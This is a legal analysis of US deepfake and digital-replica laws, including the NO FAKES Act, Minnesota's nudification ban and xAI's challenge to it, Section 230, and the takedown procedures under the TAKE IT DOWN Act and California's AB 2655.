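These texts differ in how they would treat, for example, a comedian who posts a realistic, unlabeled clip of a famous country singer gravely endorsing a tax on guitars. The clip is a joke about celebrity endorsements, the comedian earns nothing from it, and some viewers believe the endorsement is real.

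| Law | The comedian's post | A repost as real footage by someone who knows it is fake | The comedian's post if the singer died last year |
|---|---|---|---|
| NO FAKES Act as introduced | Lawful if the satire is bona fide | Possibly lawful, since the clip was produced as satire | Lawful if the satire is bona fide |
| NO FAKES Act as reported | Lawful if the satire is bona fide | Unlawful, because the new use is not satire | Lawful if the satire is bona fide |
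| Tennessee | Lawful if the First Amendment protects it | Probably unlawful | Lawful if the First Amendment protects it |
| New York | Lawful, because it is not advertising or trade | Probably lawful for the same reason | Probably lawful as satire |
| California | Lawful, because it sells and advertises nothing | Probably lawful for the same reason | Lawful as satire |

For living people, New York and California mostly avoid the satire question by limiting their laws to commercial uses, so the comedian does not need to prove that the clip is satire. The same limit leaves the singer with no likeness claim against someone who passes the clip off as real, though she might sue for defamation if it hurt her reputation.

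The federal bill would override state claims over replicas in expressive works, except for claims that existed by January 2, 2025, and state statutes specifically on sexual or election-related replicas. Tennessee's law would survive, as would California's law on replicas of dead people, which took effect one day before the cutoff. New York strengthened section 50-f in December 2025, after the cutoff, so courts might have to decide whether the older, weaker version would apply again. A filmmaker with a national audience would need to satisfy both the federal exclusions and the surviving state ones, so the narrowest exemption would often set the limit.

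### Four ways to write an exemption

Legislatures can exempt specific genres, speech protected by the First Amendment, labeled works, or works that mislead nobody. Most statutes combine these exemptions.

**A list of genres** is the easiest kind of exemption to apply. A lawyer can quickly tell a news producer whether a report about deepfakes may include a replica. But a list protects only what its drafters thought of, and it usually leaves out fiction that is neither biography nor satire. Genre is also a poor guide to harm, since a dishonest person can copy the form of a news report. Adding the words "bona fide" excludes some fakes, but it makes the list less predictable for honest speakers.

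**A reference to the First Amendment** covers all protected speech in theory, and it adjusts automatically when the Supreme Court changes the law. But it gives speakers no protection beyond what the Constitution already provides. A Tennessee filmmaker who reads the statute must still guess whether a court will ask if the film is transformative, apply a version of the *Rogers* test, or use strict scrutiny. The federal appeals court that covers Tennessee protected an artist's prints of the golfer Tiger Woods in *ETW v. Jireh Publishing* (2003), partly because they were transformative, but a painting is quite different from a perfect replica. Courts have also been reluctant to let a clause like this save a law that is otherwise too broad, because any legislature could then add one and leave speakers to work out the limits.

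Tennessee could improve its statute by reordering the words to exempt any use the First Amendment protects, including news, satire and biography. Speakers would then have both a general rule and a list. The current statute exempts a listed use only if the First Amendment also protects it.

A labeling condition is easy for most speakers to meet and lets them know in advance whether they comply. New York's original rule for dead performers accepted a conspicuous disclaimer, and California's AB 2839 tried a similar approach for political satire. The condition has serious drawbacks for comedy, because the label may spoil the joke and amounts to compelled speech. It also does little for a performer who objects that a studio replaced her, since a label does not pay her.

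Disclosing that a replica is unauthorized or AI-generated is not a defense for a publisher under the NO FAKES Act. This follows from treating a likeness as property, because disclosing an unauthorized use does not make it authorized. But the rule makes the bill harder to defend under strict scrutiny, since a court would ask why a label was not enough.

A label might still help a filmmaker prove that a documentary created no false impression. The committee's clause on coincidental resemblance provides that a disclaimer is not evidence, but the general clause on labels provides only that a disclaimer is not a defense. This difference suggests that a court could consider a label as evidence of what viewers understood.

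**An exemption that applies only if no one is misled** comes closest to limiting the law to harms that the Supreme Court has allowed governments to punish. It fits Justice Breyer's opinion in *Alvarez*, and it lets a filmmaker use a perfect replica if the audience knows it is a replica. It is also the least predictable exemption for someone publishing online, because one audience may recognize a clip as fake while another believes it. If one confused viewer is enough to lose the exemption, the law will punish good deadpan humor. The exemption also leaves a performer without a remedy against an openly synthetic film that takes work away from her.

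Whether a label should exempt a replica depends on the interest the law protects. A law against deception should exempt works that mislead nobody. A law that protects performers' livelihoods has a good reason to ignore labels, but it should cover only replicas that compete with the performer's work. The NO FAKES Act has no such limit, so it gives a politician who has never sold a performance the same right as a singer.

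### The dispute in the Senate

The Judiciary Committee approved the bill unanimously by voice vote on June 18, according to a law firm note by Donaldson (2026). Cogent Strategies reported that three Republicans, Ted Cruz, Mike Lee and Eric Schmitt, raised First Amendment concerns about it, and that Alex Padilla, a California Democrat, pointed to the burden on platforms.

On September 30, Blackburn asked the Senate to pass the bill by unanimous consent, a shortcut that any senator can block. Cruz blocked it, arguing that the bill might cover AI images like those President Trump shares on social media, or satire from sites like The Onion, according to Raw Story's *Ted Cruz torpedoes fellow Republican's signature bill on the Senate floor* (2026), which draws on a Politico report. He offered to keep working with Blackburn, who replied that the bill did not threaten free speech and was a tool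 against online scams. Coons called it "the most baked, ready-to-go AI-related bill there is", citing its hearings and committee votes.

Cruz's Onion example is weaker than it sounds. The Onion publishes mostly written text, which is not a digital replica. If it posted a realistic synthetic video of a senator, the satire exclusion would very likely apply. Trump's posts vary more. Anyone may authorize a replica of themselves, so the president can freely post replicas of himself. A realistic video of an opponent would need to fall under an exclusion, and people could dispute whether it was bona fide satire or criticism.

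Cruz objected again on November 17, citing AI videos about the Los Angeles mayoral race among his examples. Campaign videos are a better test of the bill because they mix mockery, argument and invention, and because the bill, unlike California's statute on living people, has no exclusion for political campaigns. A video that ridicules a mayor's record is satire or criticism. One that shows the mayor confessing to something she never did, with no sign of a joke, is probably neither, and California's election law might also have covered it before Judge Mendez ruled. A supporter's video that has a candidate speak invented, flattering words falls between the two. It might count as commentary, but the candidate could sue, and a court might disagree.

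The bill's sponsors say its text already addresses free speech. *Blackburn, Coons Bipartisan Bill to Protect Individuals and Creators from Deepfakes*, from Senator Marsha Blackburn's office, describes the exclusions as based on "recognized First Amendment protections". It also cites a new procedure for contesting takedowns and an exemption for libraries, archives and research institutions. This answer is fair for news, satire and biography but less convincing for fiction. Courts protected fiction in *Sarver* and the de Havilland case, but the bill protects it only when it portrays someone as themselves in a historical or biographical manner.

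EFF, a digital rights group, had urged the committee not to advance the bill. Mullin (2026), in *The NO FAKES Act Could Silence Satire, Commentary, And News*, argues for the group that the bill would make lawful speech easier to suppress. Trendacosta (2026), in *Tell Congress*, adds that it would create another layer of internet censorship instead of addressing the privacy harms of replicas. FIRE, a free speech group, has also opposed the legislation as a threat to free expression. These objections apply even if courts read the exclusions correctly, because a satirist who would win in court may still take a clip down if defending it costs more than the clip is worth.

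Bryan Lourd, the head of the talent agency CAA and a supporter of the NO FAKES Act, argued in a November 21 New York Times essay that performers and ordinary creators need control over AI copies of themselves, and that copyright and licensing principles should extend to them (Galindo, 2026, *Bryan Lourd Urges Congress to Pass NO FAKES Act*). The bill had still not passed.

The comparison with copyright also helps the critics. In *Eldred v. Ashcroft* (2003), the Supreme Court upheld longer copyright terms partly because copyright has built-in free speech protections. It covers an author's expression but not facts or ideas, and the fair use doctrine lets courts excuse copying that no list of exemptions anticipated. The NO FAKES Act has a list of exemptions but no equivalent of fair use. Adding one would answer much of Cruz's objection without protecting the scams Blackburn described, because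 a fake endorsement meant to take people's money would fail any reasonable fair use test.

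## Can a law hold the maker of the generating system liable?

Most deepfake laws apply to the people who make or share deepfakes. Minnesota's HF 1606 applies to the companies whose software produces fake nudes. xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, which makes Grok, has sued to block it. States can probably hold a company liable for building or advertising a service that makes fake nudes of real people, and perhaps for ignoring abuse it knows about. HF 1606 goes further because a company can be liable even if it did not know about the image and had tried to prevent such images.

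Minnesota legislators chose this approach after hearing from three women whose pictures the same man had altered. One of them, Jessica Guistolise, testified that he had taken a family photo from her private Facebook account and made sexual images of more than 80 other women. He apparently did not distribute the pictures, so laws against sharing intimate images did little to help his victims. Another woman, Molly Kelly, said a 12-year-old could make such an image of a classmate "in the time it takes to walk between classes".

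Grok showed how quickly a general-purpose product could do the same thing. In late December 2025, it began letting X users edit posted photographs with a short request. The Center for Countering Digital Hate, a campaign group, estimated that Grok produced about 3 million sexualized images in 11 days, including 23,000 that appeared to show children. The Minnesota Attorney General's Office cites these figures in defense of the law in *Judge again denies X.AI’s attempt to block Minnesota’s AI nudification ban* (2026). The Center extrapolated from a sample and counted people in swimwear and underwear, so its total does not show how many images were nudes. In mid-January, X said it had stopped Grok from editing pictures of real people to put them in revealing clothes.

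### What Minnesota's law prohibits

Under Minnesota Legislature's *Chapter 72--H.F.No. 1606*, anyone who owns or controls a website, app, program or other service must not let a user "nudify" an image or video with it, or do so on the user's behalf. An image counts as nudified if it meets two conditions:

- It shows an intimate part of an identifiable person that the original image did not show.
- It is so realistic that a reasonable person would believe the intimate part belongs to that person.

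"Intimate part" has the same meaning as in Minnesota's criminal law on sexual conduct, where it includes the groin, inner thigh, buttocks and breast as well as the genitals. That definition makes sense for unwanted touching, but in a law about pictures it may cover a man without a shirt or a woman in a swimsuit.

The law exempts a service that requires a "substantial application of individualized technological or artistic skill and judgment" by a human creator. An artist can therefore use ordinary editing software to retouch a photograph by hand, but a user cannot lawfully get a nude image by typing "remove her clothes." It is harder to tell whether the exemption covers programs that offer both manual tools and a box for typed requests, as Photoshop now does.

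HF 1606 lacks most of the limits that helped laws on sharing intimate images survive in court. It has no exception for consent, news, art or matters of public concern. It applies even if no one publishes the image and the company does not know about it.

The attorney general can seek a civil penalty of up to $500,000 for each unlawful access, download or use. The person depicted can also sue for up to three times their actual losses, including mental anguish, as well as punitive damages and legal fees. A separate clause forbids anyone to advertise or promote a service that nudifies images. Applying this clause to an app that promises to undress any woman is easy to defend, because the First Amendment does not protect advertisements for illegal transactions. Read literally, the clause could also cover an advertisement for a general image editor that somebody has misused.

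### The lawsuit so far

Governor Tim Walz signed HF 1606 on May 7, 2026, after legislators passed it 197 to 1. xAI sued on July 27, five days before the law took effect, and asked for a temporary restraining order two days later. Judge Donovan Frank denied the request on July 31. Frank (2026), in *Order*, reasoned that xAI did not seem to face immediate harm because it had waited nearly three months to sue.

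The Justice Department then supported part of xAI's case. In an August 18 filing, it argued that the Minnesota law reaches further than federal law and that heavy state rules could slow the AI industry, but it took no position on whether to block the law, according to The Next Web's *The Justice Department is backing xAI against Minnesota’s nudify ban*.

On September 4 Frank also refused a preliminary injunction, which would have blocked the law for the rest of the lawsuit. He found that xAI had not shown irreparable harm and that the balance of harms strongly favored the state. He did not rule on the First Amendment, and AI Challenge Watch's *X.AI LLC v. Ellison* notes that his opinion did not discuss xAI's chances of winning. xAI appealed the same day.

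The Eighth Circuit halted enforcement on October 2 in a one-sentence order that gave no reasons (CBS News' *Federal appeals court pauses Minnesota's AI "nudification" ban*). xAI had asked Frank to bar enforcement only against itself, so the order may not protect other companies.

The October order is hard to reconcile with the Eighth Circuit's ruling eight months earlier against Mary Franson, who lost her bid for an injunction against Minnesota's election deepfake law because she had delayed. xAI also delayed, but it faced much larger penalties and sued before the law it challenged took effect. Appeals courts usually consider a challenger's chance of winning before they suspend a law, so the order suggests that the judges see some merit in xAI's claim. The order gives no reasons, so it is unclear which part of the claim persuaded them.

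In early November, while the appeal was still pending, Kosseff (2026) suggested in *Musk’s Minnesota Deepfake Fight Could Define AI’s First Amendment* that the appeal might settle what state of mind an AI company must have to be liable.

### What xAI objects to and how the state replies

xAI accepts that Minnesota has a compelling interest in stopping fake nudes of people who have not consented. Its main complaint is that HF 1606 covers too much else. One of its examples, Gizmodo reported, was an AI picture that turned two politicians into sumo wrestlers: J.D. Pritzker, the governor of Illinois, and Chris Christie, who used to govern New Jersey. The potential penalties are enormous. By xAI's calculation, 100,000 images at $500,000 each would cost it $50 billion, although that is the maximum and a court could impose far less.

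The Minnesota Attorney General's Office answered these objections at length in its *Memorandum of Law in Opposition to X.AI’s Motion for a Preliminary Injunction* (2026). On swimwear, it argued that a competitive swimmer chooses to appear in public in a Speedo, whereas a fully clothed person whom software puts in one does not. That difference explains why the edit might hurt. But in making this argument, the office concedes that the law covers pictures most people would not call nude, while the evidence of trauma and missed work that legislators heard concerned pornographic fakes.

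The state said that the law exempts parody because an image must be realistic enough for a reasonable person to believe the intimate part is really the person's own. It also said that a satirist who wants a shirtless strongman version of a politician can make it in Photoshop, but the satirist would not need Photoshop if the exemption covered all satire. The realism test concerns the body, not the event, so a viewer could know that a senator never entered a boxing ring and still assume that the bare chest in the picture was his. The test probably protects images of the sumo wrestlers, whose bodies nobody would take for the governors' own, better than it protects an image of a plausible boxer.

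On consent, the state argued that an adult who wants a nude picture of herself can take one. It compared HF 1606 with the federal ban on tools that break copy protection, which a federal appeals court upheld in *Green v. Department of Justice* (2024). A teacher might want such a tool to show part of a DVD in class, but the court reasoned that the teacher could play the DVD instead. The state's argument works for a couple exchanging pictures, but less well for an actress who agrees to a synthetic nude scene because she does not want to undress in front of a camera.

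Minnesota has a better answer to the argument that an image does no harm until somebody shares it. When Grok makes a fake nude, it delivers the image to the user who asked for it, so at least one person other than the victim has already seen it. By contrast, no company supplies the image when a man draws a coworker and keeps the drawing to himself. Whether one viewer is enough to justify the law is still open, but Minnesota can say that it regulates a company's delivery of an image rather than a person's private possession of one.

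xAI also argued that Minnesota could enforce existing laws, including its deepfake statute and the TAKE IT DOWN Act. The state replied with xAI's own numbers for 2026, which were 50,000 suspended accounts, more than 70,000 reports to the national center for missing and exploited children, and 244 arrests. It reasoned that existing laws had not stopped the flood, and that more than half of victims do not know who made the images. This is good evidence that punishing users is not enough. It is weaker evidence that only strict liability would work, since Minnesota has not tried a law that requires toolmakers to take reasonable precautions.

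### Whose speech a generated image is

The state's main legal argument is that HF 1606 regulates the conduct of offering a tool with a certain function. It again cited *Green*, in which the court compared selling tools that defeat digital locks to selling lock picks for breaking into bookstores. If that comparison holds, xAI has no speech of its own at stake, and the law needs to pass intermediate scrutiny at most.

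The lock pick comparison is imperfect because a lock pick opens a door whatever the books inside say, whereas HF 1606 applies only if the software's output shows certain parts of a real person's body. An official has to look at the picture to know whether the company broke the law, which makes the law content-based under the usual test. The state answers that nudity expresses no particular idea, but the official must still check what the picture shows.

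The Supreme Court has also protected the means of making speech. In *Minneapolis Star v. Minnesota Commissioner of Revenue* (1983), which xAI cited, it struck down a special Minnesota tax on the paper and ink that newspapers used. The state replied to xAI that the newspaper was itself a speaker, while xAI only supplies a product to people who may be speakers.

A court could attribute a generated image to the user, to the company or to nobody. The closest ruling on AI output is *Garcia v. Character Technologies* (2025). Megan Garcia sued the company behind the Character.AI chatbot app after her 14-year-old son, who had talked with one of its characters for months, killed himself. Judge Anne Conway refused to dismiss most of the claims. Conway was not prepared to hold at that early stage that the chatbot's output was speech, because the company had not explained "why words strung together by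 an LLM [large language model] are speech." But she let the company rely on its users' right to receive speech. The parties agreed to settle in January 2026, so no appeals court will review the ruling.

Minnesota's brief cites *Garcia* only for the point that a chatbot can be a product under product liability law. The ruling helps the state less on the question of speech. A chatbot's reply in a long conversation may contain nothing its user chose, but a user who asks Grok for a picture of two governors as sumo wrestlers chooses the subject and the joke. The picture expresses the user's idea much as a photograph expresses the photographer's. A law that stops users from making satirical images therefore restricts their speech, even if Grok itself expresses nothing.

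xAI then has to show that it may assert its users' rights. Under the overbreadth rule, a company can usually do so if its interests match theirs. The state argued that they do not, because xAI prohibits nudification in its terms and has sued a user over it. That is a fair point about users who want fake nudes. It does not apply to users who want a swimsuit picture or a political joke, and xAI's overbreadth claim concerns them.

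The state has a stronger argument when it cites the gaps in xAI's evidence. xAI supplied detailed numbers on illegal images but none on the lawful images that HF 1606 would block, so a court cannot yet make the comparison that *Moody v. NetChoice* requires. Some of the law's applications are plainly valid, since the First Amendment does not protect obscenity or sexual images of real children.

### Liability without knowledge

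HF 1606 imposes strict liability, so a company can be liable even if it did not intend, know about or carelessly cause the violation. Jeff Kosseff, a legal scholar who wrote a history of Section 230, called the law "basically strict liability" on MPR News' *Minnesota Now with Nina Moini* (2026). He noted that it applies even if the company tried to stop the use, and asked whether it would discourage use of the whole technology.

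The leading precedent against strict liability for speech is *Smith v. California* (1959). Los Angeles had made it a crime for a bookseller to have an obscene book in the shop, whether or not he knew what was in it. The Supreme Court struck down the ordinance, although obscenity is unprotected. It reasoned that a bookseller who faced jail for any obscene book would sell only the books he had read, so customers would lose access to lawful books as well. In *Gertz v. Robert Welch* (1974), the Court applied similar reasoning to civil suits and barred states from imposing defamation liability without fault.

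*Counterman v. Colorado* (2023) extended the principle to threats. Billy Counterman had sent a singer hundreds of disturbing messages on Facebook. The Court held that the state had to prove he was at least reckless, meaning he consciously disregarded a substantial risk that she would take the messages as threats. The Court accepted that some guilty people would escape punishment, because without this requirement others would hold back lawful speech.

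A company that generates millions of pictures is in much the same position as the bookseller. It cannot have a person look at each one, and its automatic filters will miss some. If every miss may cost $500,000, it makes sense to block anything close to the legal line. xAI's changes to Grok suggest that this happens. According to Ticong (2026), in *Minnesota's AI 'Nudification' Law Already Changed Grok*, the company told the court that it had disabled nudification for users in Minnesota, added location controls, and was moderating those users' image-editing prompts over 10 percent more. The figure would be much better evidence of overblocking if xAI had shown how many of the additional blocked prompts were lawful. The state argues that the same changes prove compliance is easy, because xAI can switch off one feature and leave the rest of Grok running.

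The state can also distinguish xAI from the bookseller, who sold books that other people had written, because Grok makes the picture itself. In *United States v. X-Citement Video* (1994), a child pornography case, the Supreme Court required proof that a distributor knew a performer was a minor. The Court thought it reasonable to put more of the risk of a mistake on producers, who meet the performers and can check their ages. xAI resembles a producer because its system creates the image, but it also resembles a distributor because it never meets the person depicted and cannot easily tell whether she consented. HF 1606 applies regardless of consent, so xAI would not have to guess about it, but the statute therefore forbids more images that would otherwise be lawful.

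A recklessness requirement would probably solve most of the constitutional problem, but legislators would have to specify what the company must be reckless about. xAI knows that some users abuse Grok, but it doesn't know in advance which requests will get past its filters. In *Twitter v. Taamneh* (2023), the Supreme Court held that platforms had not aided a terrorist attack merely by knowing that terrorists were among their users. That decision interpreted an antiterrorism statute, so it does not prevent a state from requiring more of toolmakers. A state could make a company liable if it knows its service regularly produces fake nudes and fails to take reasonable precautions, such as testing its filters and fixing failures that people report. xAI would have had difficulty defending its conduct in the first weeks of January 2026 under such a rule. A company whose filter failed once despite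 serious effort would not be liable.

This rule would be slower and more expensive for victims to use, because they would need the company's internal records to prove what it knew. Under HF 1606, they need only the picture and proof of which service made it.

### Whether Section 230 covers generated images

Section 230, a federal statute, could block HF 1606 without any ruling on free speech. It bars courts from treating an online service as the publisher or speaker of information that someone else provided, and it overrides inconsistent state laws. Judge Mendez used it to strike down California's AB 2655. HF 1606 states that it does not alter Section 230, which avoids a direct conflict but leaves open what Section 230 protects.

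The protection does not cover content that the service itself helped to create or develop, even in part. In *Fair Housing Council v. Roommates.com* (2008), the Ninth Circuit considered a housemate-matching website that required users to state their sex, sexual orientation and whether they had children, and used the answers to steer them toward listings. The court held that the site had no immunity for those questions and the resulting matches, because the site had materially contributed to the alleged discrimination. The site was immune for whatever users chose to write in an open comment box.

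When someone uploads a photograph of a clothed person to Grok and asks for a nude, the model generates the nude body that makes the picture unlawful. On that reasoning, Section 230 does not protect xAI. Justice Gorsuch suggested something similar at the 2023 argument in *Gonzalez v. Google*, remarking that a system that writes poetry goes beyond selecting or organizing other people's content. The argument for immunity is that Grok is a neutral tool, like a comment box, that makes whatever users ask for. That argument is harder for xAI to make because it offered a "Spicy" mode.

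The theories that help each side on free speech could hurt it on Section 230. The state argues in its brief that Grok's image feature only helps users generate content. That supports the claim that xAI has no speech of its own, but it also implies that someone else provided the images, which Section 230 requires for immunity. The state even relies on *Dyroff v. Ultimate Software* (2019) for the idea that a tool is not content, though the Ninth Circuit held in that case that Section 230 protected the defendant. xAI would have the opposite problem if it claimed the images as its own expression, since a speaker has no immunity for its own speech. So far it has avoided the problem by describing them as images that users create, and AI Challenge Watch lists only First Amendment theories in its suit.

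### The narrower rule in the NO FAKES Act

The NO FAKES Act, the Senate bill on digital replicas, would hold toolmakers liable for products or services primarily designed to make unauthorized replicas of specific people, but it shields general-purpose generators. The 2025 version also covered tools with little other commercial use and tools marketed for making such replicas, a pattern Congress had used for devices that break copy protection. Tennessee's ELVIS Act applies more broadly, to tools whose primary purpose or function is to produce people's likenesses or voices without authorization.

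| Law | Tools it reaches | General-purpose image generator | App that undresses anyone |
|---|---|---|---|
| HF 1606 | Any service that can nudify an image without the user's technical skill | Liable for each nudified image | Liable for each nudified image |
| Tennessee's ELVIS Act | Tools whose primary purpose or function is making unauthorized likenesses | Probably not liable | Probably liable |
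| NO FAKES Act | Tools primarily designed to copy specific people | Shielded | Possibly not liable, since it copies no one in particular |

A law that focuses on a system's design fits the First Amendment better because that focus resembles a requirement of fault. A company that builds a voice model of one singer without permission has chosen its target, as Lovo allegedly did when it sold clones of two voice actors' voices. The Supreme Court used comparable reasoning for copyright in *MGM v. Grokster* (2005). Minnesota cites the case to argue that suing the distributor of a tool may be the only effective remedy. But the Court held that the file-sharing companies could be liable because they had promoted infringement. It did not make them strictly liable for whatever users did, so the case supports a law against "undress" apps more than it supports HF 1606.

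The NO FAKES rule has a serious gap for sexual deepfakes. An app that undresses women in any photograph is not designed to copy a specific woman, so a court might find that the tool provision does not cover it. A general generator that produces fake nudes at Grok's scale would also be shielded, although the users who published the images could be liable. Minnesota's law would cover both kinds of tool, and NO FAKES would probably not override it for sexually explicit images, because the bill preserves state statutes on sexual replicas. That exception might not extend to the images of swimwear and bare chests that HF 1606 covers.

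## Do takedown rules remove speech that the exemptions protect?

Judges apply exemptions when they decide lawsuits, so an exemption may not help a satirist whose video a platform removes after a complaint. The platform makes that decision itself, sometimes within two days and without hearing from the person who posted the video, and it usually risks more by keeping a lawful video than by removing one. Takedown rules can therefore suppress speech that the First Amendment, or even the same statute, protects. It is unclear how often this happens, because platforms have published very little about it.

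### The 48-hour duty in the TAKE IT DOWN Act

The U.S. Congress put the Act's removal duty in a separate section from its criminal offense. The duty applies to websites and apps that mainly host their users' material, and to sites that regularly publish intimate images without consent. It does not apply to email, broadband providers or sites that mostly publish material they select themselves.

A removal request needs four things:

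- a physical or electronic signature from the person depicted or their representative
- enough information for the platform to find the image
- a brief statement that the person believes in good faith that the image is not consensual
- contact details

After receiving a valid request, the platform must remove the image within 48 hours and make reasonable efforts to find and remove known identical copies.

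The removal duty lacks most of the limits that protect speakers from prosecution. Prosecutors must prove that what an image of an adult depicts is not a matter of public concern, but a person requesting removal does not have to address this. The exceptions for legal proceedings, medicine and education also appear only in the criminal section. Suppose the president asked a platform to remove the realistic sex video that mocks his treaty. The satirist would have a good defense in a criminal trial, but the removal section does not require the platform to consider the satire.

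The removal duty may even cover an obvious caricature, because the Act's realism test is part of its definition of a "digital forgery" and the removal section uses only the broader term "intimate visual depiction". A platform could argue that a cartoonish body is not a depiction of the real person's body, but the text does not settle the question. The Act gives "intimate visual depiction" the same meaning in both sections, and a picture of someone in a bikini does not qualify, so EFF overstates the duty when it says it could apply to any image with intimate or sexual content. However, the platform itself must quickly decide whether an image qualifies.

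The Take It Down Act has no counter-notice, a formal reply that contests a removal. It does not require the platform to tell the poster about the request, hear an appeal or restore a lawful video. Law professor Jess Miers points out in *A Takedown of the Take It Down Act* that the person making the request does not have to sign under penalty of perjury. The Act also has no penalty for a false request.

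The Take It Down Act protects a platform from liability for removing an image in good faith, based on facts that make unlawful publication apparent, even if the image turns out to be lawful. A platform that refuses a removal request has no similar protection, according to the National Law Review. The law firm Latham & Watkins advises platforms to "err on the side of removing" possibly unlawful deepfakes unless the material is clearly lawful.

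The FTC (2026) began enforcing the duty on May 19, 2026, after sending reminder letters to 15 companies, including Meta, TikTok and X. It also warned 12 nudification websites of penalties of up to $53,088 per violation, according to JURIST's *US Federal Trade Commission warns 12 'nudify' websites to comply* (2026). In September it published *How to report a platform that doesn't take down your intimate images* (2026), an alert for people whose requests had gone unanswered for 48 hours. It does not appear to have sued a platform under the Act yet.

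In its guidance for businesses, the FTC asks platforms to give each request a tracking number and to explain any refusal, so it evidently accepts that platforms may refuse some requests. The guidance does not mention appeals by posters. The FTC also encourages platforms to share hashes, or digital fingerprints, of removed images so that other platforms can block the same files. This helps victims whose pictures have spread to several sites, but it could lead other platforms to block an image that one platform removed by mistake.

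A poster who loses a lawful video has little chance of winning a suit against the platform, which is a private company and may remove what it likes. A First Amendment claim would have to target the government. In the best precedent, *Bantam Books v. Sullivan* (1963), a Rhode Island commission sent book distributors lists of titles it considered objectionable. Distributors stopped selling the books although no court had found them obscene, and the Supreme Court held the system unconstitutional. The government could answer that under the TAKE IT DOWN Act a private person starts each removal, and that the First Amendment gives most of the material little or no protection, which is a strong answer for an ordinary fake nude but a weak one for the treaty video.

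### Notices and counter-notices in the NO FAKES Act

The national replica bill has a longer procedure, which its sponsors present as a free speech safeguard. In the version that the Judiciary Committee reported in June, U.S. Senate's *NO FAKES Act of 2026* (2026), it works as follows:

1. The person depicted, or someone else with rights in their likeness, sends the platform a signed notice. The notice identifies the person and the material, and states a good-faith belief that the use is unauthorized and that no exclusion applies.
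2. The platform removes the material as soon as is technologically and practically feasible and tells both sides.
3. A platform that mainly hosts users' uploads also removes later uploads that match the material's digital fingerprint.
4. The poster may send a counter-notice explaining why the material is lawful.
5. A platform that decides to restore the material sends the complainant a copy of the counter-notice and waits at least 14 days.
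6. If the complainant sues, the material stays down, although no court has ruled on it.

At the fifth step, the bill does not require the platform to restore the content, although Donaldson's summary says that the platform does so if nobody sues within 14 days. The waiting period applies only to a platform that "opts to replace" the material, a phrase that Manatt's *Congress Reintroduces the NO FAKES Act* quoted from the introduced bill and that the committee kept. A platform can ignore a valid counter-notice, leave the material down and keep its safe harbor. A platform that does restore the material must wait at least 14 days, and the bill sets no maximum.

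Copyright law gives platforms more reason to restore material than the NO FAKES Act does. Under the Digital Millennium Copyright Act (DMCA) of 1998, to be protected from a user's claims over a removal, a platform must restore the material 10 to 14 business days after a counter-notice, unless the copyright owner sues. The NO FAKES Act has the same waiting period but lacks this incentive to restore material.

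The committee also kept the requirement that the poster sign the counter-notice by hand and have a notary witness or attest the signature in person. The complainant can sign electronically and needs no notary. The poster must also swear to a good-faith belief that the removal was a mistake, give an address and telephone number, explain which exclusion applies, and agree to be sued in federal court. If the platform decides to restore the clip, the complainant receives all of this information, so an anonymous satirist would have to reveal their identity to the politician they mocked. The complainant can also obtain the poster's identity with a subpoena, which a court clerk must issue if the paperwork is in order.

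If a platform removed a campaign parody on October 26, this fourteen-day procedure could not restore it before the November election.

Fingerprint matching can remove protected speech because a fingerprint identifies only a file, while the committee rewrote the exclusions to depend on how each person uses a replica. Suppose a stranger reposts the comedian's clip of a country singer endorsing a guitar tax and passes it off as real, and the singer complains about the repost. The platform must then remove matching files that people upload later, which could include a copy that a news site posts to explain the hoax. The comedian's original would stay up, because the matching duty covers only uploads made after the platform has processed the notice.

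Unlike the TAKE IT DOWN Act, the bill punishes false complaints. Anyone who knowingly makes a material misrepresentation in a notice owes $25,000, or actual damages plus legal fees if that is more. Sending a notice without considering the exclusions in good faith counts as a knowing misrepresentation. The Ninth Circuit adopted a similar rule for copyright in *Lenz v. Universal Music* (2015), after Universal had YouTube remove a mother's video of her toddler dancing to a Prince song.

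But the same penalty applies to counter-notices. An individual who posts an unlawful replica faces minimum damages of $5,000. A comedian who contested a clip's removal without properly considering whether it was satire would risk five times that amount.

### What one doubtful parody could cost a platform

A platform would probably remove the guitar tax clip because of the damages it could owe under the bill. Suppose the clip earns the platform $50 in advertising, and the platform's lawyers think there is a 90 percent chance that a court would accept the clip as bona fide satire.

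| Platform's choice | If the court finds satire | If the court does not |
|---|---|---|
| Remove the clip | Loses $50 | Loses $50 |
| Keep it, having tried in good faith to follow the takedown rules | Keeps $50 but usually pays its own lawyers | Owes at least $25,000 plus the singer's legal fees |
| Keep it, without such an effort | Keeps $50 but usually pays its own lawyers | Owes up to $750,000 plus the singer's legal fees |

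If the singer is certain to sue, a 10 percent chance of owing $25,000 is an expected cost of $2,500, or 50 times what the clip earns. If there is a one in ten chance that she sues, the expected cost is $250, still five times what the clip earns. Counting only damages, a platform that expected a suit would have to be more than 99.8 percent sure of winning to justify keeping the clip. Legal fees raise the expected cost further, because the platform has to pay its lawyers even if it wins.

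A platform that has not made a good-faith effort to carry out its takedown duties would owe $5,000 for each display, copy or transmission, up to the $750,000 maximum, which it would reach after 150 of these. The bill does not specify whether a platform that otherwise follows the rules shows a lack of good faith by refusing a single takedown after consideration, so a cautious lawyer would have to allow for that possibility.

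One clause limits liability to actual damages if the platform had an objectively reasonable but mistaken belief that the material was not a digital replica. The clause doesn't help with parody such as the guitar tax clip, which clearly is a replica. The dispute is over whether the satire exclusion covers the clip, and a reasonable belief about an exclusion does not limit damages.

These sums are simplified. A large platform might keep a popular clip to please its users, or defend one case to discourage weak complaints. But each notice would concern one post among millions, and the platform would owe the comedian nothing under the bill for removing the clip.

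### California's AB 2655

California passed a takedown law for election deepfakes in 2024, along with the ban on distributing them that Judge Mendez later struck down. In the months around an election, AB 2655 required large platforms to remove certain deceptive videos of candidates and officials within 72 hours of a user's report. Candidates, officials and public prosecutors could ask a court to enforce it.

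AB 2655 exempted satire and parody and, unlike its companion law, did not require them to carry a large disclaimer. But critics feared that platforms would avoid litigation by rejecting anything with a hint of satire, according to Legal Newsline. The enforcement rules gave that fear some basis, because they let politicians sue platforms for leaving a video up but gave satirists no equivalent right when platforms took one down.

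| | TAKE IT DOWN Act | NO FAKES Act as reported | AB 2655 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Removal deadline | 48 hours | As soon as feasible | 72 hours |
| Satire | No exception in the removal duty | Excluded if bona fide | Excluded |
| Who acts against a platform that refuses | The FTC | The person depicted or another rights holder | Candidates, officials and prosecutors |
| How the poster can contest a removal | No procedure | Notarized counter-notice, which the platform may ignore | No procedure |
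| Status | In force | Awaiting a Senate vote | Struck down |

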